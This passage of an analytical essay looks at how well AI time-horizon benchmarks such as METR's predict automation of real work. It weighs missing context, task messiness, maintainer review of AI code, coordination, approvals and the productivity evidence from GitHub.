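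Still, the contractors' times predicted AI performance better than the staff's did. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. With β = 1, METR's curve predicts that o1 would succeed on 83% of these four tasks if their lengths are the staff's times, and on 31% if they are the contractors' times. o1's actual average grade was 0.43. None of the three models METR tried managed to add the comments to the ten files in about 30 attempts.

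Context also changes whether an agent is worth using. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempt, and contractors took 8. A maintainer who could do a job in 5 minutes saves time by delegating it only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time (3.5 / 5). For a contractor who would need 81 minutes, a 10% success rate is enough (8 / 81).

Missing context lengthens the measured times, but skill shortens them. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. It also says that other conventions for measuring baselines could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, which is small compared with a factor of 5 to 18.

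### Converting an insider's hours

Suppose the ratio were the same for tasks of every length. A task that takes an insider eight hours would then correspond to

8 × 5 = 40 hours at the low end
8 × 18 = 144 hours at the high end

on METR's scale. An agent would need 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings of its horizon than the insider's timesheet suggests, which takes 7 to 12 months at the pace METR has measured since 2024 and 16 to 29 months at the older pace.

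The thresholds drawn from open-source tickets would rise in the same way. The horizon needed to cover 80% of tickets would go from about 3 hours to between 15 and 54 hours, and the horizon needed to cover 80% of the hours would go from about 15 hours to between 75 and 270. Conversely, a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to work that takes an insider between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, made this argument in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes. He reasoned that people who knew the code could do the same tasks in 3 to 10 minutes. He allowed a factor of ten for context and a factor of five for requiring 80% success instead of 50%. The combined factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which he converted to 40 months at seven months per doubling. At the faster pace, it would take about 16 months. Lifland raised his threshold partly for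 the same reason.

Newman's other objections largely match METR's caveats about other fields, work with other people, and results that no algorithm can score. He added that few if any of the tasks seem to require searching a large company's files for something the instructions left out. He thought allowing for messier work and other occupations might add several years, but granted that the factor of ten could already include some of the effect of tidy tasks.

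### Whether the gap closes on longer tasks

One commenter replied to Newman that the factor of 5 to 18 comes from applying months of accumulated context to a job of a few minutes. A newcomer to a month-long task has time to learn the project along the way, so the commenter guessed it would take them two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field, rather than 5 to 18 months. On that view, context adds about one doubling to a forecast of month-long work.

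Newman agreed that the gap should shrink, but he still wanted to discount the horizons of an hour or so that models had at the time. The two positions are compatible, and the dispute is about how fast the gap closes as tasks lengthen from five minutes to a month. METR's four ratios allow very different answers. On each task, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the staff did, so the figures fit a fixed 80 minutes or so for getting started as well as they fit a multiple of the staff's time.

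| Insider's time | Newcomer takes 5 to 18 times as long | Gap falls steadily from 16-fold at 5 minutes to 2-fold at a month | Newcomer needs 80 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25 to 90 minutes | 80 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 to 18 hours | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 40 to 144 hours | 37 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 840 to 3,000 hours | 330 hours | 168 hours |

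The middle column assumes that the ratio follows a straight line on a log-log plot. So someone could accept the commenter's twofold gap for a month of work and still believe that the gap for a day's work is more than fourfold.

The six SWE-bench issues that Kwa and colleagues timed suggest that the gap between newcomers and experienced workers closes quickly as tasks get longer. Newcomers took about eight times the annotators' estimates on the easiest issues but only about 10% longer than estimated on the two longer ones. Those estimates are a weak substitute for measured times from experienced workers, though. Newman wanted measurements of both groups on longer work. One of METR's six tickets took a maintainer 235 minutes, but METR reports no contractor's time to compare with it.

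Adding a fixed 80 minutes can't be right for every long task either. Kwa and colleagues cite a report that onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. One reply in a discussion of METR's benchmark, under the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, points out that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, so a newcomer has more to find out as tasks get longer.

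Newman noticed that if the gap does close, METR's trend understates progress as an insider would measure it. If newcomers always need 80 extra minutes, a task that takes them two hours takes an insider 40 minutes, and one that takes them four hours takes an insider 160 minutes. If METR's horizon doubled from two hours to four, the insider's would quadruple.

### Whether agents can read their way in

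A human newcomer learns a project by reading and asking colleagues. An agent with access to the code, the tickets and the old discussions can read far more in the same time, so the contractors' times may overstate how much the lack of context hinders the agent.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives some evidence for this. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in its developer trial. People who knew the projects had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. In 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points), the agent's code passed the original developers' tests.

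Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour. If an hour of a maintainer's time equals an hour on METR's benchmark, the curve predicts a success rate of about 43% on these issues. If it equals 5 to 18 benchmark hours, the prediction is between 4% and 13%, which is below the margin of error. The calculation uses the average length for every issue, but the result suggests that for this agent, on work that took an hour or so, the context gap was small or absent. (METR remarks in a footnote that the difference in timing might make the issues easier than its own tasks. The reverse seems right, because maintainers get more done in an hour than newcomers do.)

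These projects are close to ideal for an agent, though. All their discussions happen in public, the code is well documented, and METR checked that no issue required private knowledge. At many companies, the reasons for a decision are in a deleted message or known only to someone who has left.

Access to records also helps only if the agent uses them. In Kwa and colleagues' runs, agents that had a programming interface's manual in their working folder typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after an error. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

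### Messy tasks

Benchmark tasks leave out context, among other things. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the other omissions by scoring their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. For example, a task gets a point if it involves a novel situation, needs real-time coordination, uses up a resource that can't be replaced, or allows irreversible mistakes. Two contractors and a researcher assigned the labels.

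The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. By comparison, the researchers put "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

An agent that succeeds half the time on a task of average messiness would succeed about 11% of the time on a task of the same length with a messiness score of 8. With β = 1, that is also its success rate on a task of average messiness that is eight times as long. Extending the straight line to the messiness of a research paper would lower the success rate by 47 to 96 percentage points. The relationship can't stay linear that far, and the data include no tasks that messy from which to estimate a better one.

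The effect may also be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to make tasks harder for current models, so the correlation with failure partly reflects that choice.

Progress was about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. If that continues, messiness will delay automation by a fixed amount of time instead of slowing progress toward it. A fixed delay matters less than slower progress in Kwa and colleagues' forecast from o1 to a one-month horizon. Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast by 0.6 years, while doubling the time each doubling takes delays it by 4.8 years. Missing context would also cause a fixed delay if the ratio between newcomers' and insiders' times stays constant.

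### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

The 38% success rate in METR's *Research Update* measures only whether the agent's code passed the tests. METR's researchers also reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge. All four that had passed the tests did not include tests for major parts of their code, and most had gaps in the documentation and formatting errors. The researchers estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole issue.

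Some problems with the agent's work involved things nobody had told it. One issue asked for a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version also returned the list, which the project's version doesn't do, and the instructions didn't mention this. In another case, the agent's function worked exactly like the original, but it was longer and didn't use an existing function in the project that did part of the job.

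An online discussion of the *Research Update* included a warning not to take its absolute numbers too seriously, because the sample is so small. In METR's larger follow-up, from March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI systems without being told who had written them. They rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. They also accepted only 68% of 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had merged years before. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the AI systems' merge rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores.

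METR then calculated time horizons from both kinds of verdict:

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons rely on the annotators' rough time estimates, and several are shorter than the estimates for almost all the issues. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not that the growth rates differ. When it kept only the models that were the best of their time, the evidence that progress is slower when judged by maintainers' review mostly disappeared.

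METR doesn't claim the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post about the study, objected that the study stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and misses the improvement they had noticed with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One wrote that on his own project he merges everything and deals with the problems later. For him, the horizon judged by tests may be the relevant one.

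A test written to check one particular change may also reject a different solution that works equally well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that people write issues and pull requests for each other, often over long exchanges, so the issue text, the merged code and the tests don't always match. In METR's small check, tests rejected an equally good solution on one of 27 issues.

The sevenfold drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the factor of 5 to 18 for context partly overlap. Maintainers reject some code because it ignores the project's conventions, and knowing those conventions is part of context. Multiplying the two factors would therefore count some of the same difficulty twice.

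### Three tasks from one writer's job

Software can at least be checked with tests. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member chose three pieces of work that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI agents to attempt each one, and judged the results by whether he would use them.

The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Given the published paper and the original site, Claude Code produced a working page, but the page's forecasts differed greatly from the model's, and it lacked features such as a way to compare two scenarios. The writer guessed that the job would take someone familiar with the paper several days.

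Next, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey results. The draft left out some of the survey's questions and explained one result with claims the data didn't support. The human writer gave about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would for him. The comments fixed some problems, but others appeared, and he decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. Part of the trouble was that, even after the comments, Claude apparently knew too little about how he likes to write.

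The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes him about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

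Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, so METR's curve predicts a 73% chance of success on a two-hour task. But METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work done through a computer's screen. Shortening Opus 4.5's horizon by that much lowers the prediction to between 3% and 6%, which is much closer to what happened.

In February 2026, the writer gave these forecasts for when an agent would succeed on its first try (for the article, after two rounds of comments):

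| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | mid-2028 |

He expects AI to automate the longest task first. He expects it to automate writing the article last, although he finds that much easier than building the website, because nobody can score good writing automatically and AI companies have more to gain from improving at code. The dates are informed guesses, since the test covered only one person's work, used agents from early 2026, and involved little effort to get the best out of them.

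He also doubts that finishing all three would put him out of work. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude learned to write better ones, the hard part would become understanding the guest's answers and thinking of a good follow-up while the guest is still talking.

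## Work that depends on other people

Lists of task lengths are poorly suited to work that depends on other people's time and reactions, such as meetings, handovers, requests for information, negotiations, approvals and an interviewer's follow-up questions.

Some task lists treat meetings as short tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use half-hour meetings held five times a week to illustrate how they split working time into frequency and length. On METR's curve, an agent with an eight-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds at 94% of half-hour tasks. But METR's tasks involve no other people, so the 94% is not evidence that the agent could run a meeting.

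Other lists leave out the interaction. When Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 check their assignments, they told it that language models typically can't do the interpersonal parts of a task. Their survey could therefore include negotiating with a supplier only as something like a written negotiating plan. None of these lists count the wait for the supplier's answer, because task length includes only time spent working.

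### How much of the week goes to other people

In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked Microsoft developers in India and the United States how they had spent their last five workdays. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) surveyed developers twice during the pandemic and compared the results with an earlier study of a typical workday.

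| Developers surveyed | Coding | Meetings | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 (meetings include other communication) | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| Earlier study of a typical workday | 17% | 15% | 5% |
| Pandemic, first survey | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| Pandemic, second survey | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Kumar and colleagues invited 6,000 developers to take their survey, but only 8% completed it, and Microsoft was running a security campaign at the time. The five largest activities in the results add up to 43% of the week, and the eleven smaller ones can't make up the other 57%, so the figures are probably medians. The average share of hours spent in meetings may therefore be higher than 12%.

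Coordination doesn't necessarily fill the time that developers don't spend coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews such studies, puts active coding at 11% to 16% of the week, but cites another study in which coding, debugging and restructuring code together take more than 60%. Researchers who observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding existing code. Much of this is solitary work that a benchmark task could include.

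Counting informal conversations raises the share of work that depends on other people. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) found that developers and testers spent about two hours a day in scheduled and unscheduled meetings, a quarter of an eight-hour day. Across all the employees surveyed, including managers, the figure was 16 hours and 36 minutes a week, or about 41% of a 40-hour week. Everyone except managers reported more unplanned than planned coordination, so calendars would miss most of their coordination. In *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), 51% of developers reported more than an hour a day in meetings, and 41% reported more than an hour of messaging.

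An AI that could do everything in a developer's job except the meetings would cover at most 75% to 90% of the hours, however long a task it could handle. For the wider group of employees, the limit would be about 59%.

O*NET gives no comparable share of hours for conferring with or directing others, but job advertisements are a rough substitute. According to *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), the share of advertised jobs that involve supervising people rose from 13.8% in 2015 to 14.8% in 2025. For software developers, managing people rose from 13.7% to 17.5% of the work activities in the advertisements. These figures don't measure time, but they give no sign that developers' jobs are becoming more solitary.

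### Waiting

Waiting for other people doesn't change the horizon AI needs, but it limits how much sooner the work is finished. Suppose an architect spends 20 hours preparing a permit application and the city takes 60 working days to decide. If AI prepared the application in an hour, the permit would arrive less than two and a half working days sooner, cutting the total time by about 4%.

Faster work can also make the wait longer. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour on average for each proposed change to a program and works eight hours a day. If changes arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives

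average time until a review is finished = review time / (1 − share of the day the reviewer is busy)

With four changes a day, the average is two hours. With six it is four hours, with seven it is eight, and with eight the queue grows without limit. If the number of changes in this example doubled, the team could not keep up unless someone else helped with reviews or the reviews got shorter.

### Person-months and communication links

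Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate. Otherwise, each new person has to learn the project and stay in touch with the others. If everyone needs to talk to everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links:

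3 people: 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 links
12 people: 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 links

A team of 12 has 22 times as many pairs of people as a team of three. To see how this affects timesheets, suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of solitary work (about six person-months), everyone works 40 hours a week, and each pair has to talk for an hour a week.

| People | Links | Hours each person talks per week | Weeks to finish | Hours on the timesheets |
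|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8.8 | 1,053 |
| 12 | 66 | 11 | 2.9 | 1,379 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 | 3.0 | 3,636 |

Thirty people take slightly longer than twelve, because they spend most of the week talking to each other. Real teams avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. Twelve people in four groups of three, with one representative from each group talking to the other three representatives, need only 18 links.

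Six person-months in a company's records may be six unrelated one-month tasks or one six-month task. An AI that can handle one-month tasks would need another 2.6 doublings of its time horizon to handle the six-month task. The recorded total may also be more than one person would have needed, because it includes hours spent keeping people informed. Or it may be too low. If the team included a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer, one person would have needed far longer, or couldn't have done the project at all.

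### Whether AI would need less coordination

An AI doing the whole project could avoid much of this talking. On this view, people hold meetings because each knows only part of the project and forgets some of what the others said. A system that had read every document and message wouldn't need weekly updates.

Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar assumption when they added little more than a month to their forecasts for handling several interacting projects. They thought this skill overlapped heavily with handling complex code and long tasks. But their superhuman coder doesn't have to choose the experiments, and that choice is probably where people in an AI company most need to persuade each other.

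Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, tries to work out how much coordination the work itself requires, using a rule from the theory of distributed computing. The rule is that separate workers can get a correct result without coordinating if new information never overturns a conclusion that one of them has already reached. For example, four auditors who each inspect a different branch can combine their reports. But four managers who hire from the same budget without talking can collectively overspend even if each stays within it.

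By this test, 48 of 65 common business processes, or 74%, need no coordination to be correct, although 9 of the 48 need their steps done in the right order. The other 17 all involve allocating limited resources, such as money, staff or stock. Ju then had a language model classify 13,417 O*NET tasks, of which 42% needed no coordination. The share was lowest in management, at 32%. Ju checked the classifier against his own labels for the business processes, so the O*NET figure is less certain.

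He also had AI agents do ten tasks with and without an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and reconciles the results. Without one, agents failed every attempt at the four tasks that involved sharing limited resources, such as allocating a budget. They nearly always succeeded at the others, except that two of the three models failed 30% to 40% of the time at a task whose steps had to be done in order. The orchestrator prevented most of these failures, but using it took 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

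If a company coordinates every task, whether the task needs it or not, the avoidable share of its total spending is

(1 − f) · (c − 1) / c

Here f is the share of tasks that need coordination, and c is how many times as much a coordinated task costs as an uncoordinated one. For the business processes f is 0.26, so with c = 2.3 the avoidable share is 0.74 × 1.3 / 2.3 = 42%. Across both sets of tasks and the full range of costs, it ranges from 24% to 57%. Ju calls these upper limits, because companies already coordinate some tasks more than others, and coordination can also bring other benefits, such as speed or a consistent style.

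Ju's results partly support the view that AI would need less coordination. A single agent that allocates the whole budget can't overspend through poor communication between allocators. But it still has to get the departments to accept the result, and that negotiation was already the hard part of the job.

Even a project that few people work on also involves clients, regulators and managers outside it. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) matched AI patents from 2015 to 2019 to O*NET tasks and found that the tasks without a close match tended to be collaborative. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the patents predate chatbots and the matching was based on similar wording.

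### When a person has to sign

A task that AI can do almost entirely may still need a person's approval. A model can draft a radiology report in half the time, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign the report. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two Claude models flag tasks with an accountability barrier, meaning that law, licensing or liability requires a person to do or sign the work. The models also flagged tasks that depend on trust, care or persuasion in person. The table gives the share of each group's work that the models flagged, weighting tasks by their importance and frequency.

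| Occupations | Accountability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| Professionals | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| Clerical support workers | 10.8% | 18.0% |

Across world employment, the two models rated 35.2% of work as at least partly delegable to AI agents and only 2.5% as fully delegable. Full delegation was most common in clerical jobs, which have the fewest such barriers. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the lower rating. One model's ratings alone gave 35.3% for work that is at least partly delegable and the other's gave 51.4%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

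People could keep only a small share of the hours despite the gap between 35.2% and 2.5%. If an eight-hour report needs a 20-minute review and a signature, it isn't fully delegable, but a person spends only about 4% of the original time on it. If the signer has to repeat two hours of analysis before accepting liability, that share rises to 25%. A forecaster estimating how many staff a firm would need has to know the checking time, which the ratings don't include.

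Some of these barriers could also disappear without any progress in AI. Legislators can change who must sign a document. In office jobs, the models flagged limited access to systems, data or places in 64% to 74% of the work, even more often than accountability or trust. Employers could remove much of that barrier by giving agents accounts and permissions.

### From more code to finished software

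If people's work is the bottleneck, faster coding should increase finished software much less than it increases code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. Using autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases (published versions of a program) by 30%.

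The effect of agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, shows where the gains shrink:

| Measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

In the review queue described above, a 65% increase in pull requests would mean a reviewer receives 6.6 a day instead of four, and the average time until a review is finished would rise from two hours to 5.7.

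The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so a large amount of code makes up for very little missing review or release work. In a simplified version with one human stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is also the limit for any amount.

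Releases may have risen less than lines of code partly because AI often writes more lines for the same function, rather than because of a human bottleneck. Activity also tends to rise when developers adopt any new tool. Adopting Docker, a tool without AI for packaging software, raised commits by 23% in the long run, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on this effect. Releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code, but the increase was close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent.

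*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The effect on finished products could be even smaller, since the 3.6% figure measures only code.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose at Apple, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store but changed little at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

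The results fit the view that human work limits output, but they don't show that coordination is the cause. A developer who works alone still has to test an app, polish it and decide when to release it. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer attributes some of the bottlenecks to technical and mechanical work that AI does badly. Better AI could remove those bottlenecks even if people still had to approve the work. He also suggests smaller teams, which have fewer communication problems, and using AI to cut the paperwork around approvals.

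The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use. The limits could be tighter there than on GitHub, because managers, security teams and other departments often have to approve a release. A project that takes a year to release would also be missing from results measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, even if AI had made every month of it more productive.
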